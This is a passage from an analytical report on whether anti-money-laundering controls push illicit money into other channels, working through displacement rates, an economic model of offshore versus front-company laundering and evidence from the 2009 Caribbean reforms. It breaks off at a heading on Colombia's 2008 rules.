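# Displacement of illicit finance between channels when one channel is tightened

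## Money channels, controls and the meaning of displacement

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Governments fight it mainly by requiring banks and other firms to check who their customers are and report suspicious activity. A long-standing doubt about this approach is that money blocked from one channel will move through another. These channels include bank accounts, cash, informal transfer networks, trade, companies, property and cryptocurrency. When a government tightens controls on one of them, the money may move to a different channel, a different country or a less careful provider, which is called displacement. Some of the money may also stop moving altogether, and the value of the controls depends heavily on how much does.

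Criminals need channels because the proceeds of crime are hard to use directly. A drug dealer with a bag of banknotes can buy groceries, but will struggle to buy a house or pay a foreign supplier without someone asking where the money came from. Schmidt (2024), in *Impacts of money laundering and terrorism financing*, a study for the Australian Institute of Criminology, writes that offenders launder money to spend their profits in the legitimate economy and to fund further crime. Textbook accounts divide laundering into three stages. Placement brings the proceeds into the financial system or the retail economy, layering puts a series of transactions between the money and its origin, and integration returns it to its owner as apparently lawful wealth.

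Terrorist financing may instead start with clean money, in which case the financier needs to hide where it is going. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2025) describes lone attackers who rely on small amounts from lawful sources and petty crime.

### The main channels

Banks are useful to criminals, as they are to other customers, because they move large sums quickly and across borders. Criminals commonly disguise their use of banks with shell companies, which have no physical presence, few or no employees and little business of their own. Most shell companies are lawful. But according to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, when a shell company is registered in a foreign or offshore jurisdiction, investigators may need years to identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.

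Cash remains common in illegal markets because it is immediate, cheap to use, widely accepted and relatively anonymous. But it is bulky, so moving a large amount takes couriers and time, and the owner still has to get it over a border, into a bank or through a business.

Hawala is money transfer through brokers. A customer pays a broker in one city, a second broker pays out in another, and the two settle between themselves later, often on trust. FATF's *The role of Hawala and other similar service providers in money laundering* says hawala is distinguished by settlement outside the banks, through trade, cash or netting over a long period. People use hawala widely for legitimate purposes, according to *We don't ask questions*, a notice from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), although most of what is written about it concerns crime. FATF (2026) reports cases in which launderers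 moved more than €500 million through underground banking and hawala within a few months.

Trade-based laundering moves value across borders by misdescribing or mispricing goods. If an invoice overstates what a shipment is worth, the importer can send the excess money abroad as part of what looks like an ordinary payment for goods.

A front company sells real goods or services, and its owner mixes illicit money with the takings so that all of it looks earned. Restaurants and grocery shops are suitable because they already deposit large amounts of cash. Property serves more to store money. A single purchase can absorb a large sum, and a later sale or rent gives the money a source that looks legitimate.

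Cryptocurrency lets people transfer value online without a bank. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies that hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and are often issued by a company that can freeze holdings. Mixers pool coins from many users so that outsiders struggle to link deposits to withdrawals. Guarantee marketplaces, many of them on the messaging service Telegram, hold payments in escrow for sellers of laundering and fraud services. Anyone who wants to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money needs a conversion point, such as an exchange that trades it for bank money. The U.S. Treasury judges that far less money is still laundered through digital assets than by conventional means, although offenders whose crimes begin in cryptocurrency may use little else.

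### What the rules require, and who writes them

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require private firms to do most of the checking. Banks and other covered businesses must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. In the United States, businesses must report receiving more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction or several related ones, and travellers must report carrying more than that across the border. Since 2018, certain American financial institutions have had to verify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts.

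Coverage is uneven and changes over time. In March 2025 the US government narrowed a separate duty on companies to report their owners to cover only firms formed abroad and registered to do business in the country. Firms also respond to the rules in ways legislators did not intend. A bank that finds a type of customer too risky may close the whole group's accounts, a practice known as de-risking, so lawful customers also have to find another channel.

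FATF, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. It adopted the present Recommendations in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). The amendments have addressed one channel after another. FATF extended the standard to cryptocurrency in 2018 and 2019, then strengthened the provisions on beneficial owners of companies in 2022 and of trusts and similar arrangements in 2023. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations, but FATF itself cannot investigate anyone or seize anything.

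FATF can examine countries and publicise its findings, though it has no police powers. In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries assess a country's system. According to FATF's *More about mutual evaluations*, the country has to demonstrate that its framework works. FATF also publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the milder list and left Iran, North Korea and Burma on the more severe one. The US Treasury's financial crime bureau then told American institutions to take FATF's position into account in their own policies. Through such instructions, FATF's listings affect banks' decisions about customers.

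### Controls as a way of denying resources

Governments justify these controls largely as a way to deny criminals resources. At its October 2025 meeting, FATF (2025) committed itself to "deprive criminals around the world of their ill-gotten gains". The reasoning is that crime is less attractive if offenders cannot enjoy the profits, and that an organisation can do less if it cannot pay people or buy supplies. Some of the officials and industry staff whom Schmidt interviewed supported the first point, saying that criminal groups care a great deal about losing their wealth.

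Participants in the same interviews saw the rules' benefit against terrorism less in directly preventing the funding of attacks than in the financial intelligence the reports produce, which investigators combine with other information. Displacement does not harm these two aims equally. If money moves from a bank to a more expensive channel and only part of it arrives, the rules have still partly prevented the funding. But investigators may lose the intelligence as soon as the money leaves the bank, however little of it arrives.

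There is little direct evidence that denial works. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a summary of a summit of about 170 practitioners, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscation remains small and nobody measures the preventive effect. FATF also found major or structural deficiencies in how 69% of assessed jurisdictions investigate and prosecute terrorist financing and secure convictions. Disappointing results from AML rules may therefore reflect weak enforcement as well as displacement.

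### The claim that money migrates

FATF wrote in 2006 that when governments act against certain methods of laundering, "criminal activities tend to migrate to other methods". The economists Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) open *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations* with this sentence and call this displacement "leakage". In its *Best Practices Paper on Trade Based Money Laundering*, FATF predicted more specifically that abuse of trade would become more attractive as controls on other techniques improved.

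The mechanism is plausible. Colella and colleagues describe the channels as a menu of options, each with a cost and a chance of detection. Enforcement against one channel changes how it compares with the others, so criminals choose again. Economists have also modelled this choice formally. But the 2006 sentence doesn't state how much money moves, and "tend to migrate" would be true whether the share was 5% or 95%. The stronger saying that laundered money moves like water implies that a control stops almost none of it, and that needs much stronger evidence.

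When a channel is tightened, money can move to a different channel, place or service. FATF had displacement across channels in mind, as when a front company replaces an offshore account. Money can also move to the same kind of account in a laxer country, or from a closed cryptocurrency exchange to a rival. Someone who tracks only channel totals will miss the last two, because the total for bank accounts or for cryptocurrency may barely change.

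Deterrence occurs when the measure stops offenders from earning or moving illicit money at all. For example, a fraud that depends on quick payouts may no longer be worth running. Seizure also takes money from offenders, but it should be counted separately because they had earned the money and tried to move it. Some offenders hold money for later, as cash in storage or coins in a dormant wallet, and an observer who looks too early will mistake the delay for deterrence.

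The opposite of displacement is what criminologists call diffusion of benefits, in which a measure against one channel also reduces illicit use of others. For example, if bank records lead police to a broker who also handles cash and trade deals, his arrest reduces illicit use of all three channels, even though the measure applied only to banks.

### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the rise in illicit finance that a measure causes in other channels, divided by the fall in the targeted channel.

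Suppose one channel carries 100 units of illicit money and, for simplicity, the other channels carry none. A new measure cuts the first channel to 40 units, and the others rise to 45. The displacement rate is the rise in the other channels divided by the fall in the first, which is 45/60, or 75%. The total illicit money moved falls by 15%, from 100 units to 85.

Tightening a channel can raise the cost of moving money as well as reduce the volume moved. Colella and colleagues cite an older estimate that financial firms handling the early stages charge up to 8% of the proceeds. If the fee in the example is 5% in the old channel and 12% in the new one, 95 units reach their owners before the measure. Afterwards, the old channel delivers 38 units (40 less 5%) and the new one 39.6 (45 less 12%), for a total of 77.6, a fall of 17.4 units, or 18%. Of that loss, 14.25 units come from money that no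 longer moves and 3.15 from the higher fee in the new channel.

The same assumptions give quite different results at other displacement rates:

| Displacement rate | Total moved | Delivered after costs | Fall in money delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 38.0 | 60% |
| 50% | 70 | 64.4 | 32% |
| 75% | 85 | 77.6 | 18% |
| 100% | 100 | 90.8 | 4% |

Even complete displacement costs the criminals a little in this example, and the price difference between the channels determines how much. If the replacement cost 40% instead of 12%, full displacement would cut the money delivered by 22%. So a measure with a high displacement rate can still do damage if the channel it closes is expensive to replace. However, the extra cost is often someone else's income, such as the fee a drug gang pays to a professional launderer.

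The rate can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. It is negative when the benefits of tightening one channel spread and the other channels shrink. It can exceed 100% when a group has fixed bills to pay. If the 60 units lost from the tightened channel used to deliver 57, the group must send almost 65 through a more expensive channel to deliver the same amount, a rate of about 108%.

### Why the rate is hard to measure

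Both halves of the fraction concern money that its owners are hiding. Colella and colleagues cite a 2011 United Nations estimate that launderers process between 2.3% and 5.5% of world output each year. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, so the estimate would be too imprecise to show the effect of any single measure. Schmidt calls the total elusive and recommends studying particular forms of laundering or particular sectors.

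Seizures and suspicious transaction reports can mislead because they rise both when there is more illicit money and when police or banks look harder. The problem is worst for displacement, because money tends to move from channels with good records to channels with poor ones. The data then show the fall in the first channel but not the rise in the second, which makes a control look more successful than it was.

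Double counting also distorts the figures. In one case described by the U.S. Treasury, more than $36.9 million from fraud victims moved from U.S. bank accounts to a Bahamian company's account, and then to Cambodia as stablecoins. The same dollars could appear in separate tallies of laundering through banks, offshore companies and cryptocurrency.

Researchers therefore look for indirect signs and for a fair comparison. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a measure with the change in an unaffected group. Colella and colleagues studied Caribbean financial centres that tightened their AML rules, mostly in 2009. They used leaked offshore records to identify US counties that already had financial links to those centres. If launderers in those counties switched to front companies at home, the number of businesses should have grown more in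 closely linked counties than in others. A simple before-and-after count could not have separated the effect of the reform from that of the deep recession in 2009. In a hypothetical case where businesses grew by 6% in linked counties and 4% elsewhere, the method would attribute two percentage points to the reform and the rest to nationwide factors.

That inference is sound only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the reform. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the reform, but cannot observe whether they would have continued to do so without it.

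Displacement can distort estimates of a measure's effect if money moves into the comparison group. In the worked example, the targeted channel fell by 60 units and the others rose by 45. A researcher who treated the other channels as an untouched comparison group would estimate an effect of 105 units, seven times the 15 that actually left the system. The more money moves to the other channels, the more effective the measure appears.

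A well-chosen comparison group avoids this, but it may still not yield a displacement rate, which requires measuring the fall in one channel and the rise in another in the same unit. Colella and colleagues compare counts of offshore links with counts of business establishments, and they cannot separate front companies from shell companies in their data. Counts like these can show that launderers switched channels, but not how much money they shifted.

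## What economic theory predicts when one channel is tightened

Economists often explain displacement with a physical comparison. Alessandro Peri likens it to squeezing a balloon in CU Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026), a university article about his work with Colella and Maskus. Minto, Kosse and colleagues (2026), in *From cash to crypto*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, compare it to a waterbed, which rises in one place when pressed in another. Like the saying that laundered money moves like water, both comparisons assume that the total amount of illicit money stays the same. A formal model can't settle whether that is true, but its assumptions are explicit, so a reader can change them and see how much the result changes.

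*Unintended Consequences of Anti-Money-Laundering Regulations* (Colella, Maskus and Peri, 2026) began as pure theory, with data added later. The *Economic Journal* published the final version in April 2026. The full derivation of the model is in the 2024 draft.

### Two channels and one criminal group

Colella and colleagues imagine a criminal group that sells illicit goods to residents of a US county and has an amount E of illicit money to launder. The group can send the money through offshore accounts or put it into front companies in the county. It wants as much clean money as possible.

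The group gets back a share α, between 0 and 1, of every unit it sends offshore. In the paper's example, it gets back 75 cents of each dollar and spends the other 25 cents on hiding where the money came from. The share is the same however much the group sends. Stricter AML rules on offshore finance lower α.

To launder through front companies, the group spends an amount z of dirty money on setting up and running businesses whose customers pay in clean money. Free entry of competitors keeps profits at zero, so a front company takes in exactly what the group spends on it, and the group would lose nothing if the authorities confiscated nothing. But the authorities are assumed to confiscate a share of the front companies' revenue equal to the front companies' share of all businesses in the county. If one business in ten is a front, the group loses a tenth of its fronts' revenue. Peri gives the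 example that someone who bought every restaurant in Boulder, Colorado, would probably face an audit, while someone who bought a few restaurants, some florists and some car dealerships might not.

The model is easier to solve if the total number of businesses stays fixed. Let K be the combined revenue of every business in the county. A group that spends z on front companies then owns a share z/K of the total, and it chooses z to maximise

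α(E − z) + z(1 − z/K)

The first term is the clean money that comes back from offshore and the second is the clean money from front companies. Putting one more unit into front companies adds 1 − 2z/K. The 2 appears because an extra front company can be confiscated itself and also draws attention to the ones the group already owns. The group keeps moving money into front companies until the last unit earns only α, the amount it would have earned offshore. Setting 1 − 2z/K equal to α gives

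z = K(1 − α)/2

so front companies make up a share (1 − α)/2 of all businesses. Colella and colleagues obtain the same share in their full model, where the number of businesses can change.

### What switching recovers

Suppose the group has 400 units to launder, the county's businesses take in 1,000, and the offshore channel returns 0.75 per unit sent. The group puts 125 units into front companies and sends 275 offshore. Regulators then tighten the offshore channel so that it returns only 0.60.

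| | Sent offshore | Put into front companies | Clean money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tightening | 275 | 125 | 315.6 |
| After, if nobody switched | 275 | 125 | 274.4 |
| After, with switching | 200 | 200 | 280.0 |

The offshore channel loses 75 units and front companies gain 75, a displacement rate of 100%. The group still loses 35.6 units of clean money, about 11% of what it had before, so judging the measure by volumes alone would wrongly make it look like a complete failure. Without switching, the group would lose 41.3 units, so switching prevents only about 14% of the loss.

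Switching helps so little because each additional unit moved into a front company earns less than the one before. The first unit earns 0.75 there instead of 0.60 offshore, a gain of 0.15. The last unit earns 0.60 in either place, so moving it gains nothing. The average gain is 0.075 per unit, or about 5.6 across the 75 units moved.

Closing the offshore channel entirely would push all 400 units into front companies and leave the group with 240, a loss of 24%. The group would already have moved everything once the offshore return fell to 0.20, so tightening that channel further would have no additional effect. The reform might not affect a smaller group at all. A group with 100 units would have used only front companies from the start, because even its last unit earns 0.80 there. Colella and colleagues similarly predict no response in places with little dirty money to launder.

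The model predicts the direction of displacement much more reliably than its size. At a return of 0.75, one business in eight has to be a front before the group sends any money offshore. Even if offshore laundering cost only 8%, the threshold would be one in 25. *Hiding Filthy Lucre in Plain Sight* (Maskus, Peri and Rubinchik, 2021), the first version of the paper, quotes an estimate that the whole US market for illegal drugs was worth around $109 billion in 2010. That was less than 1% of the country's output. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that drug sellers in an average county would have had no need to launder money in the Caribbean. A detection risk that rises more steeply would remove this problem, and the paper notes that other curves of the same general shape also work, but the theory offers no way to choose among them.

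In the full model, new front companies compete with lawful businesses and drive some out, but they also pay wages, which residents spend locally. The model predicts that, on balance, both the total number of businesses and the share that are fronts rise, so front companies must grow by at least as large a percentage as businesses overall. Researchers can check the predicted rise in the total against official statistics, which do not count fronts separately. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, a summary of the published paper, reports that the total rose by about 0.6% in the exposed counties. Under the model, that figure is a lower bound on the growth rate of front companies, but not on the number added, since lawful businesses may have grown as well. The bound also depends on an assumption that new entrants make customers more sensitive to price and so reduce profit margins.

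### Backups that stay cheap

If the alternative channel, unlike front companies, can absorb any amount at a constant cost, it limits how much a group loses when regulators tighten the first channel. Suppose a group moves 100 units through a channel that returns 0.75 of each unit as clean money, and a second channel returns 0.70 on any amount. The group starts with 75 units of clean money. If regulators cut the first channel's return to 0.60, the group moves everything to the second and keeps 70. It would lose the same 5 units if regulators shut the first channel completely.

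Changing the cost or the capacity of the backup changes the result a great deal. The losses in this table are in units of clean money, out of the original 75:

| Next-best channel | Loss if the main channel returns 0.60 | Loss if the main channel closes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 75 |
| Returns 0.50, no limit | 15 | 25 |
| Returns 0.70, takes at most 30 units | 12 | 54 |
| Returns 0.70, no limit | 5 | 5 |

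With a backup that returns 0.50, nobody switches when the main channel falls to 0.60, so an observer would find no displacement. Yet the same backup would save the group 50 units if the main channel closed. Displacement rates can also mislead when the backup has a limit of 30. When the main channel falls to 0.60, 30 units leave it and all 30 arrive in the backup, so displacement is complete, but the group still suffers four-fifths of the loss it would have had with no backup.

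Regulators therefore gain most from tightening a backup once they have tightened the main channel. If they cut the 0.70 channel to 0.60 while the main one still returns 0.75, the group loses nothing, because it wasn't using the backup. If they have already cut the main channel to 0.60, cutting the backup to 0.60 as well raises the group's loss from 5 to 15. By this arithmetic, Peri's call for enforcement that covers financial and non-financial channels together makes sense, at least where the next-best channel is cheap and has plenty of capacity.

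Real channels differ in this way. Minto and colleagues rank payment methods by how likely someone is to notice illicit use, which depends largely on whether a bank or other intermediary sits between payer and payee. They rank cash as the hardest to monitor, followed by cryptocurrency that people hold in their own wallets. On that ranking alone, criminals should prefer cash, but they argue that its bulk may cap the harm it does, and they suspect that self-held cryptocurrency may therefore be more attractive. In the table's terms, cash resembles the backup with a limit, and self-held cryptocurrency may be closer to the one without, at least until its owner needs ordinary money. The ranking is a set of hypotheses. Minto and colleagues mostly set aside differences in speed and price, and they don't estimate how much money would move.

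### When higher costs reduce crime

So far the group has had a fixed amount of money, E, to launder through only two channels. Every unit that leaves one channel has to enter the other, so a displacement rate of 100% follows from the model's assumptions. Colella and colleagues also assume that the two channels are substitutes, citing FATF's 2006 remark about criminals migrating to other methods. Their theory can show what substitution would lead to, but it can't be evidence that displacement outweighs deterrence.

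The argument for the fixed E is that AML rules don't seem to have reduced demand for drugs. The 2021 version cites record opium production in 2017, despite tighter rules. The 2022 revision, under the same title (Maskus, Peri and Rubinchik, 2022), cites United Nations figures showing that the number of drug users rose from 210 million in 2009 to 269 million in 2018, or from 4.8% to 5.3% of people aged 15 to 64. These trends make it less likely that the rules greatly reduced drug sales, but they don't show how many users there would have been under looser rules. Drugs are also a favourable case for the assumption, because many customers are addicted and will keep buying, which isn't true of investment fraud.

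The answer changes if E can vary. By the formula for z, the amount that goes into front companies depends only on K and α, so a group that earns one more dirty unit sends it offshore and keeps α of it. Tightening therefore cuts the reward for extra crime from 0.75 to 0.60, or 20%, however the group has rearranged the rest of its money.

Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% fall in this reward leads the group to earn 0.5% less from crime. E then falls by 10%, from 400 to 360. Front companies still receive 200, the offshore channel receives 160, and the group ends up with 256 units of clean money instead of 280. Offshore flows have fallen by 115 and front companies have gained 75, a displacement rate of 65%. Under the same assumption, if the group had the unlimited 0.70 backup, its reward would fall by only about 7% and it would earn about 3% less from crime, so the displacement rate would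 be roughly 97%. A cheap backup therefore weakens deterrence as well as limiting the group's losses.

The theory does not supply the 0.5, which probably depends on how long after the rule change one measures it. When a new rule takes effect, criminals have already earned the money they are holding, so a fixed E reasonably describes the first few months. Over several years they can change trades or recruit fewer people. Groups with fixed bills may instead commit more crime to make up the shortfall.

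### Terrorists and airport metal detectors

Economists tested the idea of substitution on terrorism long before they applied it to laundering. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler assumed that a terrorist group, like a firm, economises on scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to require more resources, Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a rational group switches to similar types. The metal detectors that the United States and other countries installed in airports from January 1973 provided a good test, because they made it harder to hijack a plane but no harder to kidnap someone in the street.

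Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent history of all types, and tested whether the numbers shifted after each of six policies. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents, but kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run.

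Some attack types turned out to be complements, meaning that a measure against one also reduces the other. Laundering channels could be complements too. A group that needs a bank account to pay for its offshore companies will use fewer of them if it loses the account. The two-channel model leaves out this possibility.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that hijackings dropped sharply in the three years after January 1973 while other hostage-taking rose. They think terrorists accepted kidnapping as a replacement because it can also yield ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity. Kidnapping caused more casualties than hijacking in the 1970s, so the displaced attacks were in some respects worse than the ones the detectors stopped. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers found threats that the detectors couldn't pick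 up. Similarly, a money channel could recover as launderers learn to satisfy a new check, in which case α would gradually rise again.

Incidents are easier to count than illicit money, but they are a crude unit. A hijacking with a hundred passengers and the kidnapping of one businessman each count as one, so the figures can't yield a meaningful displacement rate. The method also relies on timing, so anything else that discouraged hijackers from early 1973 could be mistaken for an effect of the metal detectors. Other evidence supports the fall in hijackings more strongly than the switch to other kinds of attack. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to programme evaluations, describes a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security in the early 1970s and found fewer hijackings. Public Safety Canada says only that there may be displacement to other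 kinds of terrorism, and adds that there are hardly any high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler distinguish defensive measures, which make a particular attack harder, from proactive ones, which reduce a group's total resources. They count measures against a group's finances as proactive because a group can avoid a guarded airport by choosing another target but cannot recover lost money that way. Tightening one money channel has both effects. In the first worked example, the group reroutes 75 units, much as it would switch targets to avoid a guarded airport, and has 35.6 units less to spend on everything else.

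### Evidence from crime prevention

Criminologists have studied displacement in burglary, robbery and street drug markets for decades, and their findings are more encouraging. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which aims to make specific crimes harder or riskier to commit. Many allowed checks for more than one kind of displacement. Across more than 570 checks, the review found displacement in 26% and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

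The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, gives the counts by type:

| What offenders might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Target | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Method | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Time | 31 | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 572 | 146 | 152 |

Displacement and diffusion of benefits are nearly tied in the totals only because of the checks on neighbouring streets, which make up almost half the sample. Benefits often spread to the streets around a police operation. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in only 17%. A launderer who replaces an offshore account with a front company is changing method, so the checks on method are a closer comparison than the checks on neighbouring streets. However, only 49 checks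 looked at method, and most found neither effect.

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, whether a few crimes moved or nearly all of them did, so it is not a displacement rate. Guerette and Bowers could compare amounts in only 13 studies, and only for movement between places. When crime moved in those studies, the increase nearby was usually smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the projects still reduced crime on average. A 1993 review by Eck reached a similar conclusion, finding substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies.

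Researchers may also have missed some displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that offenders can move to areas that provide no data, or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Studies of laundering can miss displacement in the same way.

According to the Center, how readily offenders switch depends on how motivated they are, how well they know the alternatives, and how many opportunities are within reach. A casual shoplifter who meets new security at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for an equally profitable alternative, but they need time to learn an unfamiliar method, so crime falls for a while. Professional launderers are highly motivated and may already know several channels, so the average result for street crime probably understates how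 much they would switch.

In one of the Center's examples, Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques. Cheque fraud fell greatly, with no sign of an increase in a range of other crimes that researchers thought offenders might turn to. This result may not carry over to laundering. Cheque fraud uses the payment method to commit the crime, so blocking that method prevents the proceeds from arising, whereas a drug dealer whose bank refuses a deposit has already earned the money and still has to put it somewhere.

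## Natural experiments with anti-money-laundering rules for banks

Regulators do not tighten bank rules in randomly chosen places, so economists look for natural experiments, in which a reform happens to affect some places much more than others. Four teams have studied AML rules this way, in the Caribbean, Colombia, the United States and the countries that FATF evaluates. Only the team that studied the Caribbean set out to find displacement. The others studied how the rules affected lending, business and trade, but their results also give clues about what happened to the money.

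### The Caribbean reforms of 2009

The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, a regional body that applies FATF's standards, began a round of mutual evaluations in 2008, and its members tightened their laws and supervision in response. Colella and colleagues dated the change using the evaluation reports on seven jurisdictions, including Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. They scored each jurisdiction every year from 0 to 3 on 49 recommendations and expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum. Bermuda's score ranged from 43% to 96%. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands account for 94% of the documented links between these jurisdictions and the United States. Both began to enforce new rules firmly in 2009, so Colella and colleagues treat 2009 as the year of the reform.

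To identify which parts of the United States the reform would affect, Colella and colleagues used four leaks of offshore records, including the Panama Papers and the Paradise Papers, which connect American addresses to companies and trusts on the islands. They counted each county's links that existed by the end of 2004, well before the reform, and took the logarithm of one plus that number. A county with no links scores 0, one with ten scores 2.4 and one with a thousand scores 6.9. The average score is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 1.2.

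Colella and colleagues studied about 3,080 counties from 2005 to 2015. They compared counties within the same state and year, so anything that affected a whole state equally cannot explain the differences between them. They adjusted for population, income and spending, and allowed for the recession to have affected counties differently depending on how rich they were and how high their unemployment was in 2004.

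After the reform, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 3% fall in offshore links and a 0.6% rise in the number of businesses. RFBerlin gives the same two figures for the published version. A standard deviation is small here, roughly the difference between a county with no links in the leaked records and one with two or three. The county with two or three links would have lost about a tenth of one link and, if it had the average of 2,557 businesses, gained about 15 more. One offshore company can hold far more money than a small business such as a florist takes in, and the leaks probably miss many connections. Even so, the leaked links are at best a rough sign of how much offshore business a county did, and they may also reflect other features of counties with a lot of offshore business.

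If launderers opened the extra businesses, growth should have been strongest in the trades that suit a front company. Colella and colleagues used a list of 50 industries that are vulnerable to laundering under American AML criteria. In exposed counties, the share of businesses rose in the list's cash-intensive and other high-risk trades, such as restaurants, florists, parking garages and used-car dealers. The share in money services and non-bank finance fell, and the share in all other industries showed no clear change.

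The new businesses also looked like fronts in some respects. The effect on the number of newly opened businesses was about three times as large as the effect on the total number of businesses. The share of businesses with fewer than 20 employees rose, and the new ones hired relatively few people. According to RFBerlin, the published version adds that the new businesses had unusually high revenue per employee, as a company would if it mixed drug money with its takings.

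The increase in the number of businesses was also larger in the roughly 600 US counties officially designated as high-intensity drug trafficking areas, at about 0.7% per standard deviation of exposure, compared with 0.3% elsewhere. The effect was about four times as large for offshore links that ran through China or Hong Kong as for other links. The US Drug Enforcement Administration has reported that Asian laundering networks charge low fees, so Colella and colleagues infer that criminals with these connections had been sending more money offshore and had more to bring home.

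Some of the money may have gone into property instead. Buyers in exposed counties became more likely to pay cash, defined here as buying with no recorded mortgage.

### Why the national estimate doubled

In the 2024 draft, Colella and colleagues estimated that the reform had moved about $7 billion into American front companies. The published estimate is 47,000 additional businesses worth $14 billion.

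The draft estimates that a county with average exposure and the average number of businesses gained eight businesses. It values each at $295,000, based on the median sale price of an American business, which gives about $2.4 million per county, or $7 billion nationwide, and implies about 25,000 additional businesses across the country. The published figures work out at $298,000 per business, so almost all of the increase from the draft to the published estimate comes from the number of businesses rather than their value.

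RFBerlin says only that the researchers scaled the county effects up to the national level. The counties in the draft have about 7.9 million businesses, and 0.6% of 7.9 million is 47,000, so the published estimate seems to apply the effect of a full standard deviation of exposure, 1.2, to every business in the country. The draft used the average exposure of 0.62, about half as much. If this is right, the estimate doubled because the researchers scaled up the same result differently, not because they found more laundering.

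Neither method gives a true national total. That would require multiplying each county's exposure by its number of businesses and adding up the results. Exposed counties are often big cities with many businesses, so this would probably give a larger figure than the draft's. However, the method can only compare counties with one another. If someone opened a restaurant in an exposed city instead of in a rural county, the gap between the two would widen even though the national number of businesses was the same.

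The $14 billion is what the businesses might sell for, not the amount of money laundered through them. A front company can launder several times its own value, or hardly anything. *Money laundering* (2025), a notice from Colella's university, the Università della Svizzera italiana, puts the sum at about 10% of the annual US market for illegal drugs, but this compares the value of businesses that opened over several years with one year of drug sales.

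### Front companies or the financial crisis

Nobody has identified any of the 47,000 businesses as a front, and Peri describes the evidence as indirect in the CU Boulder article. The argument for displacement depends on ruling out other reasons why exposed counties gained businesses after 2009, most obviously the financial crisis. Offshore links cluster in big cities and financial centres, where firms may have closed offshore companies to save money. If big cities also recovered faster than small towns, the data would show fewer links and more businesses even if no launderer had changed channel.

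Before 2008, the number of businesses followed similar paths in more and less exposed counties. Those were not recession years, however, so Colella and colleagues also ran a more demanding version that also lets dense and urban counties follow their own paths. The draft gives yearly results for both versions. In this table they are converted to the effect of one standard deviation of exposure, relative to 2008:

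| Year | Links, main version | Businesses, main version | Links, with urban controls | Businesses, with urban controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −0.4% | −0.09% | +2.1% | −0.05% |
| 2007 | +0.2% | −0.01% | +0.3% | −0.01% |
| 2009 | −0.8% | +0.22% | −1.0% | +0.18% |
| 2011 | −2.1% | +0.62% | −3.0% | +0.37% |
| 2013 | −4.8% | +0.76% | −6.8% | +0.48% |
| 2015 | −6.0% | +0.64% | −6.9% | +0.35% |

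Adding the urban controls reduces the estimated growth in businesses, averaged over 2009 to 2015, by more than a third. If the published estimate of 47,000 businesses shrank in proportion, it would fall below 30,000. With these controls, exposed counties were already losing links before the reform, at about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2008, compared with about 1% a year afterwards. The reform may therefore explain only part of the decline in links.

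The timing doesn't match perfectly either. In the main version, most of the growth in businesses had happened by 2011, but only about a third of the eventual fall in links had. People may stop using an offshore company long before they close it, which would explain the delay. But an urban recovery unrelated to the islands could produce the same pattern.

A financial crisis could also produce several of the supporting results, which weakens them as evidence of displacement. A credit crisis shrinks lenders, which are among the financial businesses whose share fell. It makes mortgages harder to get, so a larger share of buyers pay cash. Laid-off workers may start small businesses with no employees. A crisis is a less likely explanation for high revenue per employee, since a struggling new café usually has low sales. The stronger effect in drug trafficking areas also supports the displacement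 explanation, although these counties tend to be larger and richer and may have recovered from the crisis differently.

Tax evasion is another possible explanation, because the islands are tax havens as well as laundering havens. Colella and colleagues found no effect on domestic investment by listed companies, so large firms moving profits out of tax havens are unlikely to explain the result. This finding doesn't rule out that owners of private firms brought home untaxed income they had hidden in Bermuda.

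Colella and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. If launderers set up fronts in less exposed counties, for example, growth would rise in the comparison group and the measured gap would be too small. That is a fair point, but the urban controls suggest an error in the other direction, and nobody knows which error is larger. Some launderers probably opened businesses in place of offshore accounts, but how many did so is much less certain than a figure of 47,000 suggests.

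### Colombia's 2008 rules

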